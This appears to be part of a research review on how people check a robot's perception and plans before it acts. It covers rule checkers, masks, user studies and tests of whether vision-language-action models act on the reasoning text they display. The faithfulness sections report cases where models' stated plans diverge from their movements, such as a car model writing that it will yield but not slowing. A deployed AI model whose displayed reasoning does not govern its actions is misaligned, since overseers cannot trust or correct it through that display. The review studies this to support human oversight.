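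Ten people, four of whom had never programmed a robot, then used the system to extend a plan for wiping part of a tray so that it covered the whole surface. Of the 24 revisions, they judged four partly satisfactory and three unsatisfactory. For those three, they restored the earlier version and tried again. The experimenter also rated the revisions and mostly agreed with the participants, which suggests that they read the new trees with some care. But the participants knew from the start what was wrong with the plan, so the study doesn't measure how well people find errors they haven't been told about.

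GPT-4o also made mistakes that would take some thought to catch. In a test of 20 requests to pour more or less water, it handled 17 correctly. When asked to "leave a little less space in the glass", it reduced the angle of the jug, which pours less water instead of more. A person rereading that tree would see a sensible pouring plan and would have to realise that the angle had changed in the wrong direction.

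### Rules that software enforces

A person can approve a set of rules and let software test the plan against them, instead of reading every step. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) does this for plans written by a language model. It extracts rules from the user's request, translates them into formal logic and shows them to the user in plain English. The user ticks the correct ones and sets how strictly each should apply. A model checker, a program that examines every state the plan passes through, then lists any broken rules. The language model has up to three attempts to produce a plan that passes.

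The logic adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). G p means that p is always true, and F p means that p becomes true at some point. The expression p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, which must eventually happen. For the drink example, a user might want

F (can in bin) ∧ G ¬(drill in gripper)

For example, a plan might have to follow two rules: the can must end up in the bin, and the gripper must never hold the drill. A plan to recycle the drill would break the second rule even if it looked sensible, and the user would not have to spot the faulty step. But somebody has to think of that rule, because if no rule mentions the drill, a plan that throws away both objects will pass.

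Another risk is that users approve the English version of a rule, but the software enforces a formula that may not match it. In one example from the paper's table of rule templates, the English version requires a cleaning robot to continue until it has finished or its battery runs out, but the formula requires it to continue until it has finished or its battery is *not* dead. A fully charged robot would satisfy that formula without cleaning anything, and a user who read only the English would have no reason to object. Some rules may also go unchecked, because the model checker tests only a sample of them, and the less strict a rule is, the less likely it is to be in the sample.

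Twelve people tried VeriPlan, without a robot, on tasks such as scheduling a week, cooking for a dinner party and escorting members of a family to a counselling room. They rated the full system higher than a language model alone for performance, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. When Lee and colleagues removed the step in which people confirm the rules, five participants gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misread their requests. So some people noticed wrong rules, but the study measured their opinions of the system, not how many wrong rules they approved.

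### Which errors software can find alone

Software can also look for faults in a plan without any rules from the user. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses a language model to check a robot's plan one action at a time. The software first translates the task into a temporal logic formula. For each action, the language model receives the neighbouring steps and the relevant terms from the formula, then decides whether to keep the action, move it, remove it or insert a missing step before it. In the paper's example, a plan for making tea has two pouring steps but no step that adds tea to the cup. The corrected plan removes the second pouring and adds a tea bag.

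The overall results were less impressive than this example. A small language model with about a billion parameters generated the plans, which were for household tasks. The table compares the errors in the plans before and after a check by a version of Claude, a much larger model.

| Errors per plan | Before checking | After checking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps out of order | 16.48 | 9.47 | 43% |
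| Unnecessary steps | 9.14 | 8.32 | 9% |
| Missing steps | 10.28 | 10.17 | 1% |

When the small model did the checking itself, the number of missing steps rose to 11.18. The formal logic contributed little, since Claude still reduced the order errors to 9.80 without it.

The error counts may be too high because the researchers compared each plan with a reference plan and counted harmless alternatives as mistakes. They also checked the order of steps position by position, so if a plan omits the first step, every later step counts as out of order. Stronger planning models would make fewer mistakes, so these percentages may not apply to current robots.

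With those reservations, an automatic check could do part of the work of checking the order of steps, and perhaps catch an obvious repetition. Rules can also flag forbidden actions, and written preconditions can expose physically impossible steps. Finding missing steps is mostly left to the person, although people are also poor at noticing omissions. The person also has to judge whether the plan is for the right task, because this kind of software would detect little wrong with a well-ordered plan for the wrong one, such as recycling the drill.

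### Comparing the formats

None of these studies compared how long people took to read the different formats. The times in the table are rough estimates for the drink example, which involves only a few objects and a plan of four or five steps.

| Format | What it can reveal | What it hides | Time to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of objects | A wrong entry, such as "drill" | Which of two cans the robot means, what it will do with it, and any object it has missed | 1–2 seconds |
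| Mask | The wrong object, the wrong can or a bad outline | The task, the order of actions and any object missing from the mask | 1–2 seconds, plus a look at the table |
| Boxes and points on the image | The wrong object, a poor place to grip, or an unmarked can that is still in view | The order of actions and what happens after the grip | 2–5 seconds |
| Path on the image | The wrong destination or a route across an obstacle | Height, speed and later changes of path | 2–5 seconds |
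| Symbolic plan | Wrong, missing or badly ordered steps | Exact positions and angles, and which object in the scene "can" refers to | 5–15 seconds |
| Rules with a model checker | A rule the person didn't intend, and steps that break a rule | Anything that no rule covers, and faulty translations | 5–15 seconds for the rules |
| Simulated preview | Collisions, drops and the final result | Errors in the digital copy | As long as the preview runs |

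The time needed to check a list grows with the number of relevant objects. At a second per entry, the 59 colours and textures in the study by Peng and colleagues would take about a minute. The time needed to check a plan grows with the number of steps. A mask is always a single image, but checking it takes longer when there are more objects on the real table to compare it with.

Each format can also supply information that another leaves out. A box around a can shows which can the step "pick up can" refers to, and the plan shows what the robot will do with it. Together, they would reveal most of the mistakes that matter in the drink example, and a person could probably read both in under 20 seconds. A simulated preview would reveal more, but few people would want to watch one every time the robot handles an unopened can or a sturdy drill.

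## Tests of whether robots act on what they show

Deleting "drill" from the robot's list achieves nothing if the arm reaches for the drill anyway. A human check therefore depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the displayed representation governs the robot's behaviour. In the earlier worked example, a check prevented 29% of errors when the robot acted on 90% of the repairs. If the robot acted on only 20%, an equally careful person would prevent about 6%.

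A robot can perform better when it displays its reasoning, even if that reasoning isn't faithful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "functional" reasoning, which leads to better actions, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose its actions. So a robot's higher success rate after writing out boxes or subtasks doesn't show that changing a box would change the movement, which can only be tested by changing the box.

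### Policies that see only the mask

The main version of language-guided abstraction gives the policy only the mask, so a drill deleted from the mask cannot draw the arm toward it, whatever the policy has learned. Peng and colleagues call the version that adds the original image more conservative, but it is a weaker checkpoint because the drill is still visible in that image and the policy must learn in training to ignore it.

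Policies built around masks depend on them. *RADAR* (2026), which describes a robot that collects its own training data, reports success rates of 80% to 100% on three tasks with a mask and 0% to 10% without one. In *HSC-VLA* (2026), a two-armed robot in dense clutter succeeded in 80% of attempts with a mask the software kept updating, 69% with a mask it computed once, and 56% with no mask.

The fixed mask did far worse on a longer job, in which the robot had to collect several bowls. The robot succeeded in 10% of attempts with the fixed mask, 40% with no mask and 72% with an updated mask. The bowls moved during the job, so the fixed mask blanked out regions that had become relevant. However, updating the mask could bring back the drill that a person had deleted from the first one, unless the system stores that correction.

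A mask-only policy also gets no information about whatever the mask removes. *RoboMP-DINOv2* (2026) points out that this can include an obstacle, a supporting surface or another robot arm, and proposes using the mask to highlight objects within the full scene instead. In the drink example, deleting the drill stops the robot from picking it up but might cause the arm to hit it. Peng and colleagues allowed for this in a simulated sweeping task, where the mask had to include the object to avoid as well as the target. "Can, drill" could then be a correct list, but a person might delete "drill" by mistake because a plain list doesn't distinguish objects to take from objects to avoid.

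### Editing the text before the robot moves

In many vision-language-action models, the same network writes the text and produces the movements. Foutter and colleagues describe such a model as

π(a, z | o) = π(z | o) × π(a | z, o)

Here, o is what the robot observes, z is the text it writes and a is its action. The second factor contains o as well as z, so the network can choose a movement from the camera image without using its text. The direct test is to overwrite z, keep o the same and see whether a changes to match. In the driving example, replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" should make the car turn right.

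Checking whether text and movement agree is easier but proves less. A network given an image of a can may write "pick up can" and reach for the can because of the image, without the words affecting the movement. Foutter and colleagues show that under their definition a faithful model's text always agrees with its actions, but a model whose text agrees with its actions is not necessarily faithful.

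Two groups have tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a few sentences before each batch of ten movements, by overwriting those sentences, and their results appear to conflict. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the same 100 simulated episodes with different text.

| Text that the network received | Task success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| A correct description | 89% |
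| Its own, with the objects changed | 87% |
| Its own, with the actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

All of these differences could be due to chance, although the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten percentage points. The edits changed the gripper commands in 19% to 27% of cases. But gibberish changed them slightly more often than a correct description did, so the text affected the robot's movements, but not through its meaning.

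Karnik and colleagues also compared the model's unedited text with its gripper's movements over 1,509 episodes. When the text called for a grasp or a release, the fingers moved that way 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time, and hardly moved the other 76%. Some of the cases with little movement are probably harmless, since the text may mention a grasp while the arm is still on its way to the object, but movements in the opposite direction are harder to dismiss as harmless.

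The same researchers then trained a second model to correct the text as the robot wrote it, much as a careful person might. The corrections raised the accuracy of statements about what the gripper was holding from 69% to 90%, but task success barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found much larger effects in the same model. They used ten simulated tasks that share one scene and swapped the names of objects in the text, the instruction or both. The robot succeeded in 97.3% of episodes when both were correct. Wrong names in the text lowered this to 76.5%, even with the right instruction. A wrong instruction, with text that followed from it, lowered success to 11.5%. When the researchers kept the wrong instruction but inserted the text the model would have written for the right one, success rose to 59.3%. The correct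 text recovered more than half of the loss, well short of the near-complete recovery the researchers had predicted.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the conflict. These ten tasks share a scene, so the robot cannot tell from the camera image which one the person wants. In three other sets of tasks, the scene or a fixed type of goal gives the robot more of this information, and swapping names in the text lowered the success rate by only 3 to 6 percentage points, too little for a test of 100 episodes to detect. The kind of word also matters. According to Karnik and colleagues, Trinh and colleagues found that the movements respond to object names but not to spatial terms or the order of steps. On this evidence, a person might redirect DeepThinkVLA by changing "drill" to "can", at least if both were plausible targets, but changing "release" to "hold" would probably have little effect.

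Text has more influence in some other models. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment that gave a model called GraspVLA text for one task and an instruction for another. The model completed the task in the text in 94% of trials and the task in the instruction in none. They also cite a test by Zawalski and colleagues in which rewriting the text once per attempt in response to human feedback raised a robot's success on its hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. This is the most encouraging result for a checkpoint based on written reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often people would notice that the text needed rewriting.

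### Cars that brake but turn the wrong way

Driving models allow a finer measurement because they output a path, and shifts in a path can be measured in metres. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the text of four such models and measured how far the planned path moved. To isolate the effect of changed meaning, they subtracted the movement caused by a harmless paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras to give a sense of scale.

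For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the text's meaning moved the path on average only about 3% as far as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16% as far. These networks apparently need some text in that position, but its content makes little difference. Alpamayo-1.5 responded more, at 14% to 19%. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so even a small fraction of its effect can be a large movement. Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's text moved the end of its path by about two metres on average, more than half the width of a typical traffic lane.

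The researchers also checked whether unedited text agreed with the path. When AutoVLA's text mentioned a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155, slightly below chance. Yet AutoVLA barely responded to edits. Someone who judged the two models by watching them drive would trust AutoVLA's text more, even though correcting it would change the path less. Alpamayo-1.5's low score may partly reflect the measure, since a path that moves slightly left can still end on the right if the road bends that way.

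Corrections about speed seem to work better in Alpamayo-1.5. When Karnik and colleagues used their correcting model on 300 difficult simulated drives, Alpamayo's text mentioned braking more than twice as often, and the share of drives with a collision fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. In one scene, the original text called for accelerating because the light for traffic going straight was green, but the car was turning left and the left-turn arrow was yellow. With the corrected text, the car slowed to a stop.

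Even braking does not always match a model's stated plan. Foutter and colleagues edited a cyclist into a street scene, and Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave the model contradictory reasons in another scene, and its path did not change. Each result comes from a single scene, so the results show only that such failures happen.

### Corrections that enter as a new input

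A person can correct MolmoAct by drawing a path on the camera image to replace the model's own, rather than through the network's text. Lee and colleagues trained the model for this on more than 10 million examples with the correct path drawn in.

The researchers tested drawn paths in only 15 trials, in which the user had to redirect the arm from one bowl to another. The 75% success rate is evidence that the arm follows lines that people draw. The researchers didn't edit the line the model displays, so the test doesn't show whether the arm will follow that line when a user approves it.

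Contact points work in a similar way. In *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), the policy receives the point where the gripper should touch the object. When the simulator supplied the correct point, performance stayed steady as the researchers added other objects. When a vision-language model chose the point, the robot picked up the wrong object more often as clutter increased. The policy appears to go to whatever point it receives, so correcting a wrong point should help the robot pick up the right object.

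Boxes have been tested only indirectly, in the experiment where correct labels slightly improved RoboInter's predicted movements. A stricter test would put the box around the wrong object and check whether the arm moved toward that object.

### Choosing movements that match the plan

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with models that write a correct plan and then fail to carry it out. On one set of familiar tasks, the written plans of the paper's model were always right, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan's next step was to pick up the soup, but the arm picked up the cream cheese.

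Their remedy is a filter that works while the robot is running and needs no retraining. After the model writes the next step of its plan, it generates ten candidate sequences of movements. The software simulates each one up to the point where the model would write another step. GPT-4o then compares an image from the start of the task with the predicted final image and decides whether the step has succeeded. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

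With the filter, the robot succeeded in 94% to 97% of attempts at familiar tasks. On new combinations of skills it had already learned, the filter improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods. In the hardest test, which changed the background and the camera's position, the robot succeeded only 45% of the time, but this was over 17% better than the next-best method.

All of these tests ran in simulation, and the filter made its predictions with copies of the same simulator. On a real robot, the predictions would be less accurate. The filter also can't help if all ten candidates are bad. GPT-4o receives only the beginning and predicted end of each sequence, so one that passes too close to someone's hand could look the same as a safe one.

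The filter could be useful at a checkpoint because it can give the approved words some influence over the robot's actions even if they don't affect the network's output. If a person changed "pick up drill" to "pick up can", the filter should reject any sequence that ends with the drill in the gripper. However, Wu and colleagues didn't test human-edited plans, and a network that strongly favors picking up the drill might never produce a sequence that picks up the can.

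### Training on the reasoning that predicts action

Another approach leaves out the kinds of text that don't help the robot choose an action. *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (Ganai, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, R&B-EnCoRe. A large AI model first annotates recorded demonstrations with several kinds of reasoning, such as a plan, a list of visible objects or an explanation of the next move. The researchers then randomly drop some kinds from each example and train a network on what remains.

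The network learns two jobs. One is to write reasoning and choose an action from the scene, and the other is to explain a known action in hindsight. Each candidate text Z receives the weight

w(Z) = p(Z, A | C) ÷ q(Z | C, A)

where C is the scene and task, and A is the demonstrated action. The top of the fraction is the probability that the network would write this text and then choose the right action. The bottom is the probability that it would write the text if it already knew the action. Text that sounds natural only in hindsight therefore scores badly. The method samples texts in proportion to their weights and trains the final model on them.

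The selection filtered out boxes around irrelevant objects, and Ganai and colleagues found that listing every visible object could distract and slow the robot. Legged robots benefited most from text describing what the surrounding structures allowed them to do, while driving models relied on text about goals and constraints. The selective models raised success at handling objects by 28% and navigation scores by 101%, and lowered a measure of collisions by 21%, compared with models that used every kind of reasoning.

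A person checking the robot may need information that doesn't help the robot act. A full list of visible objects would show whether the software had detected the second can, and a box around the drill would show that it had detected the drill but labeled it as something else. Designers could generate that information for the screen without feeding it to the policy, but then editing it would not change the robot's actions. The method also selects text that predicts the action, and only an overwrite test could show whether that text controls it.

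Foutter and colleagues instead trained a driving model to make each stage of its output follow from the one before, from the scene description to the path. This raised the share of fully consistent outputs to 61%, from 43% with training for accurate paths alone, but the average path error grew slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. In 66 scenes with an added hazard, such as a fire on the road, the model responded correctly in both its text and its path only 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about two scenes. None of the models had trained on AI-edited images, which may have made the test unusually hard.

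### When the plan is right and the grip fails

A robot can also go for the right object and drop it. This execution failure would happen even if the display were perfectly faithful. In *Verify2Act*, Eze and Crick (2026) counted such failures separately from planning failures on a low-cost robot arm that moved coloured blocks. They classed a failed attempt as a planning failure if the plan could not have reached the goal even with every step carried out properly, and as an execution failure otherwise.

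Each version of the system made 60 attempts, ten at each of six tasks. In the simplest version, GPT-4o proposed a plan and the arm carried it out, succeeding 32 times. Only 4 of the 60 plans were wrong, so at least 24 of the 28 failures came from execution. (The published percentages for this version add up to 103%, so the exact split is uncertain.) A person who corrected every wrong plan could have raised the success rate from 53% to at most 60%.

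The full Verify2Act system checks plans automatically. GPT-4o proposes three plans, a second model predicts how the scene would change under each, and a third scores the predictions before the arm moves. All 60 plans it carried out were correct, and 50 succeeded. The other ten failed because of errors in gripping or placing a block.

However, better plans can explain at most 4 of the 18 extra successes. The rest came from fewer slips, although every version used the same gripping and placing skills. The chosen plans may have been easier to carry out, or the difference could easily be chance, with only ten attempts per task. The automatic check also increased planning time from 3.4 seconds to 24. A person could probably have read all three of these short plans in less time.

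Simple block tasks produce few planning errors for a person to catch, and harder tasks would produce more. But the same count of planning errors and slips would be useful for any robot that a person checks before it acts, because if nearly all failures are slips, a better gripper will help more than a better display.

### Which corrections have force

A correction has the most effect when it changes the only input that tells the robot which object to act on. This is the case for mask-only policies and for symbolic plans that call fixed skills, like those in Verify2Act, where changing "red block" to "blue block" changes the command that the arm receives. Corrections to points and drawn paths are the next most effective, if the model was trained on them. Corrections to text are the least reliable when the same network produces both the text and the movements. The text's influence on the movements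 ranges from almost complete in GraspVLA to barely detectable in ORION, and in DeepThinkVLA it depends on which word the person changes.

An engineer can tell these cases apart by deliberately making a wrong edit, but not by looking at the screen. With a can and a brush on the table, the engineer could change "can" to "brush" in the list and see which one the arm picks up. If it still picks up the can, the screen should not offer that edit, because a person who has just corrected the list has good reason to stop watching the arm.

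## Experiments in which people check a robot's perception or plan

Even a robot that acts on every correction depends on people to notice its errors. In several experiments, researchers showed people what a robot had detected, understood or planned, and recorded how they responded. Only some of these experiments counted missed errors, and in those, people missed errors far more often than would be acceptable for a household robot.

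### Six objects on a shelf

In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task* (2024), 31 visitors to a science and technology museum in Vienna showed a robot where to keep six objects, including a measuring tape, a multimeter and some wood glue, by arranging them on shelves. The robot was Pepper, a humanoid with a built-in tablet. Pepper scanned the objects with its camera. It then described where each one was, either in speech, as labelled icons on the tablet, or both, and asked whether this was correct. If the visitor said no, Pepper moved to the right and scanned again. Every visitor tried all three versions, for a total of 93 interactions.

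The software made enough errors by itself that the researchers didn't plant any. Of its 122 scans, 58 contained at least one error. It missed an object 69 times, reported one that wasn't there 7 times, and put one in the wrong place 4 times. The researchers compared these errors with what the visitors told Pepper and later wrote on a questionnaire.

| Outcome | Interactions |
|---|---|
| There was no detection error, and the visitor reported none | 41 |
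| There was a detection error, and the visitor identified it | 31 |
| There was no detection error, but the visitor reported another problem, such as Pepper mishearing them | 12 |
| The visitor's judgement was wrong or incomplete | 9 |

Of the nine wrong or incomplete judgements, two came from visitors who reported no error although objects were missing. Another two came from one visitor, who each time reported one missing object but overlooked a second. In two more, visitors did not report an object that Pepper had wrongly added, although one mentioned it to a researcher and the other stopped nodding when Pepper named it. In a further two, visitors complained that the display couldn't show one object behind another, and one of them also overlooked a missing object. In the last, a visitor reported an error that the researchers could not find.

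According to the study, visitors correctly judged in 90.3% of interactions whether Pepper had made a detection error. But this figure includes interactions without errors. In the 39 interactions with detection errors, visitors identified them in 31, or 79%.

The 79% figure overstates the catch rate for a checkpoint, where the robot would act on the answer it received. In 7 of the 31 interactions, the visitor told Pepper that everything was correct and reported the error only on the questionnaire. Excluding those leaves 24 of 39, or 62%. Some other visitors may have objected after spotting only part of the problem, which would raise the rate, but to no more than 74%, because Pepper scanned again only 29 times.

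When visitors objected, Pepper scanned again, but at least 19 of the 29 second scans still contained an error. Visitors could tell Pepper that it was wrong but could not add the missing object themselves.

The list was unusually easy to check. The visitors had just put the six objects on the shelves themselves, so they already knew the right answer. Nothing else was on the shelves, and they didn't have to decide which objects mattered for a task. When using the tablet, Pepper turned so that the left side of the picture matched the left side of the shelves. Errors appeared in 42% of interactions, so people had good reason to keep checking.

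Many visitors knew where to look for detection errors because they had tried to cause them. Eleven said in interviews that they had tested the robot, for example by placing one object behind another. They did this more in later interactions, and the number of visitors who encountered a detection error rose from 11 in the first interaction to 17 in the third. A person checking a list of things to throw away doesn't have this advance knowledge of where errors are likely.

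Pepper couldn't pick anything up, so a missed error had no consequences. Visitors may therefore have taken less care, and caught fewer errors, than they would with a robot that was about to act.

Five of the nine wrong or incomplete judgements occurred with speech alone, two with the tablet alone and two with both. These numbers are too small to rank the displays, but one case points to a weakness of speech. Pepper described only three of the six objects, and the visitor confirmed the description while telling a researcher that some objects were missing. Everything Pepper had said was true, so "correct" was a reasonable answer. If Pepper had added that it had found only three objects, the visitor would probably have rejected the description.

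### Putting a missing object back

Unlike the museum visitors, who could not correct Pepper's list, participants in another experiment could correct what a robot had perceived. In *Happily Error After*, Wozniak, Stower and colleagues (2023) placed a hammer, a screwdriver and a banana in front of a robot arm and made its software miss one of them in every trial. The 56 participants saw a virtual copy of the table, on a screen or in a virtual-reality headset, together with live camera images. They chose the missing object from a menu, put it in the right place and watched a virtual arm pick it up before sending the movement to the real arm.

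The experiment provides little evidence about whether people would notice an error unprompted, because the instructions told them to correct the robot and one of three objects was always missing. It does show that a repair can take much longer than deleting a word from a list. In the practice trial, people took about two and a half minutes to add and place the object using the screen, and more than three and a half using the headset. They spent much of that time learning the controls, and headset users got faster in later trials.

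The repairs were also slightly inaccurate. In the practice trial, people placed the virtual object an average of 4 to 5 centimetres from the real object's position. That would be close enough to tell a robot that a second can exists, but a gripper relying on the position might miss the can.

### Judging where an arm will go

Judging whether a planned movement will hit something is harder than noticing that an object is missing. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays*, let people check such plans before the arm moved, using a HoloLens, a headset that adds graphics to the wearer's view of the room. The wearer sets a target position for the gripper with hand gestures and says "plan". A trail of virtual arms then appears along the path the real arm would take. The wearer can say "move" to approve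 the plan or ask for another, which will almost certainly be different because the planning software has a random element.

To test the display, the researchers asked 32 people to judge whether each of 14 arm movements over a table of blocks would hit a block. Half would, but participants didn't know the proportion. Each person judged the movements with the headset, with the same trail on an ordinary monitor, and with no display. With no display, they watched the real arm and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

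| Method | Correct judgements | Sensitivity (d′) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 1.79 | 12 seconds |
| Monitor | 66% | 0.94 | 19 seconds |
| Watching the arm | 60% | 0.79 | Not comparable |

Guessing would give 50% correct judgements and a sensitivity of 0. The headset was clearly better than the monitor, probably because people could walk around the table and see the planned path from any side. The difference between the monitor and watching the arm could be due to chance. That comparison is also rough because everyone watched the arm first and had to decide while it was moving. Still, showing the movement on a flat screen in advance gave people little or no advantage over a stop button, which is a warning for designers who plan to use such a display.

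Even with the headset, people were wrong about a quarter of the time. If they were equally good at recognising collisions and safe movements, and 5% of a robot's planned movements would hit something, they would catch 38 of the 50 collisions in 1,000 movements but also reject 228 safe movements. Only 14% of their rejections would be right, and few people would put up with that for long. Software can check for collisions with any object it has detected, so a person's effort is better spent looking for objects it has missed.

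A display can also help people work around an error without rejecting the plan. Newbury, Cosgun and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Robot Intent for Object Handovers with Augmented Reality*, had 16 people hand a cube to a robot arm. A headset showed an outline of the cube where the software had located it, and the gripper's planned position. In half the conditions, the researchers shifted the software's estimate by about 10 centimetres, so participants had to move the cube to where the gripper was heading.

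With the shifted estimate, 10 handovers failed when the headset showed nothing and 4 failed when it showed the outline and gripper. Without the shift, 4 failed either way. Participants completed a combined 48 handovers in each condition, so a difference of six failures could easily be chance. The experiment measured how well people compensated for an error, and they could not reject the plan. In a home, though, moving the can to where the robot expects it might be quicker than correcting the display.

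### Predicting whether a plan will work

A person checking a symbolic plan has to imagine what will happen when the robot carries it out. Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026), in *PerceptTwin*, tested whether a simulation makes this easier. Their software converts a robot's map of a room into a simulated copy and runs the plan there. They asked 93 people to predict whether plans for a one-armed robot would succeed. Participants saw either a video of the simulated run or a video of the original map, a point cloud (dots marking the surfaces that the robot's sensors had measured). Both came with a picture of the scene.

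Some of the plans broke a precondition. One had the robot pick up all the blocks in a tower before putting any down, and another had it open a fridge while holding a mug. In a third, the robot was too short to place a traffic cone on top of a dumpster. Other plans ran to the end but might leave the blocks in the wrong order. The simulation improved people's predictions by up to 18% on average for plans that broke a precondition, but the improvement for plans that ran to the end was not statistically significant.

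The simulator can display an error message when a precondition fails, which makes the result for broken preconditions less impressive. Participants who saw the message only had to believe it to judge the plan correctly. Every plan in this group failed, so the experiment also can't show whether the simulation would lead people to reject good plans of the same kind.

Software that can display such a message can also stop the plan without asking anyone. Elsewhere in the paper, Gauthier and colleagues send the planner the simulator's messages and a second language model's assessment of whether the final state of the simulated room matches the task. After up to five rounds of feedback, the success rate of GPT-5's plans rose from 24% to 88%, excluding a bomb task that the robot was never supposed to complete. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025) also uses a judge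 model instead of a person to look for faulty steps.

People still have to find plans that run without errors but produce the wrong result. The second language model can find some of these too, and the researchers agreed with nearly all of its final verdicts. However, it twice rejected a tower of blocks on the mistaken basis that the tower belonged inside a box. It also receives information only from the simulated room, so it could not detect that a can was missing from the robot's map.

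### Thinking with two hands

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people struggled with broken preconditions because they interpreted the action names in terms of how a person would perform the actions. To put a mug in the fridge, most people can pick up the mug and then open the door with the other hand. A one-armed robot has to open the door first, because it has no free hand while holding the mug.

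The participants knew that the robot had only one arm. This is a problem for model reconciliation, which tries to prevent such mistakes by telling people the facts they lack. If the explanation is right, people can know the relevant fact and still not apply it when they read a plan. The experiment did not test the explanation directly, which it could have done by, for example, renaming "pick up" as "fill the only gripper".

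The planner made similar mistakes, even though its prompt also specified a single arm. When it had to put a pepper in a cooler, it failed mainly by breaking preconditions. The researchers think it may have learned to plan for two hands from text written by people. If so, a person checking the plans is a poor safeguard against these errors, because they would tend to miss the same ones.

A system can show a robot's limits while the person is giving the instruction. *Explainable OOHRI* (Wang, Kari and Abtahi, 2026) presents X-OOHRI, in which a person wearing a headset instructs a robot by moving virtual copies of the objects in a room. If the robot can't carry out a move, the copy turns red and a label gives the reason, such as "Too high to reach". The person can then choose another object, accept a solution that the system proposes, or help the robot by hand.

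Fourteen people used the system to give instructions for moving a book, filling a bottle and vacuuming a floor. All agreed that it helped them understand what the robots couldn't do. When the researchers asked them to describe those limits, 9 mentioned that the robot couldn't vacuum under objects and 7 that it couldn't open a closed door. The study had no comparison group and no physical robot, so it doesn't show that people understood more than they would have from a written list of limits.

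It also doesn't measure whether they would catch an error, because the researchers had already checked by hand the descriptions of the objects and robots that an AI model generated. In normal use, the model might misjudge the weight of a bottle it can't see into, to use the researchers' example. The system might then block a move the robot could manage, or allow one it couldn't. People who had learned to rely on the red warnings would have little reason to question either decision.

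### Confirming what the robot heard

A robot can also make an error before it has a plan, by misunderstanding the instruction. Perlmutter, Kernfeld and Cakmak, in *Situated Language Understanding with Human-like and Visualization-Based Transparency* (2016), had 20 people give spoken commands to PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. In each session, a participant asked it to do 15 things, such as picking up a red cup or cleaning a picture. The robot pointed at the object or surface it had identified, said what it had understood and asked, "is that correct?" If the person said no, the robot asked for the command again.

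In one session, a screen also showed the objects the robot had detected, where the person was pointing, the words it had recognised and the command it had worked out. In another, people saw a similar display in a virtual-reality headset. The researchers recorded whether each command a person confirmed was the one they were supposed to give, so the results include wrong commands that people failed to catch.

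The confirmed commands were significantly more accurate with the screen than with speech and pointing alone. So without the screen, people approved some wrong commands even though the robot told them what it was about to do. The screen also let them see where a misunderstanding came from. One participant learned that the robot had misheard "dust" as "does", so it found no action in the command.

These results do not show what share of the robot's mistakes people caught, because the screen also changed how people gave commands. Twelve of the 20 participants used the robot's own labels at least once, for example by telling it to pick up "object 72". Pointing helped identify the target in about 30% of commands, up from about 10%. So the robot may have made fewer mistakes for people to catch. Everyone also did the session without a display first, so the researchers had to estimate how much of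 the improvement was due to practice.

After ten commands, the researchers removed the display, and its benefit disappeared for the remaining five. People had apparently not learned enough about the robot's weaknesses to manage without it. They seemed unaware of this, because they rated their understanding of what the robot could interpret very highly in every session, with or without a display.

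### When the robot names its own doubt

A robot could tell people where an error is most likely, so they don't have to search the whole display. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, tested a version of this idea with a robot that learns from demonstrations. Someone guides the arm by hand several times to show it how to carry a mug across a table. If the mug is upright every time but its distance from a laptop varies, the robot can't determine whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

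The researchers express the problem as a formula for the probability of a demonstration τ:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here, φᵢ(τ) measures a feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop. The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Because the formula multiplies θᵢ by βᵢ, when βᵢ is zero the demonstrations look the same whether or not the person cares about the feature.

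The software looks for features that vary more across the demonstrations than they would if the person had been controlling them. A language model first removes features that are unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says which feature it is still uncertain about, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations.

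In one experiment, twelve people taught a real robot arm by demonstration. The researchers told them all four goals in advance: keep the mug upright, keep it low over the table, avoid the laptop, and avoid people. Before people gave new demonstrations, the robot named the feature it was unsure of, carried out the movement it would currently choose, or gave no guidance. A score for how well the robot's learned preferences matched the goals rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.016 when it showed its movement and by 0.018 when it gave no guidance.

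These changes are small, and the gain depended on the software taking into account which feature people were trying to correct. When the robot had named a feature, people changed their demonstrations, and the software gave that feature extra weight. Without the extra weight, the same demonstrations lowered the score by 0.017, about as much as the others.

After watching the robot make a faulty movement, people often concentrated on the wrong feature, even though they knew all four goals. This is the more important finding for a checkpoint, because it means that people who see an error in a preview may not know what to correct. When the robot named the feature, nearly everyone reported concentrating on it.

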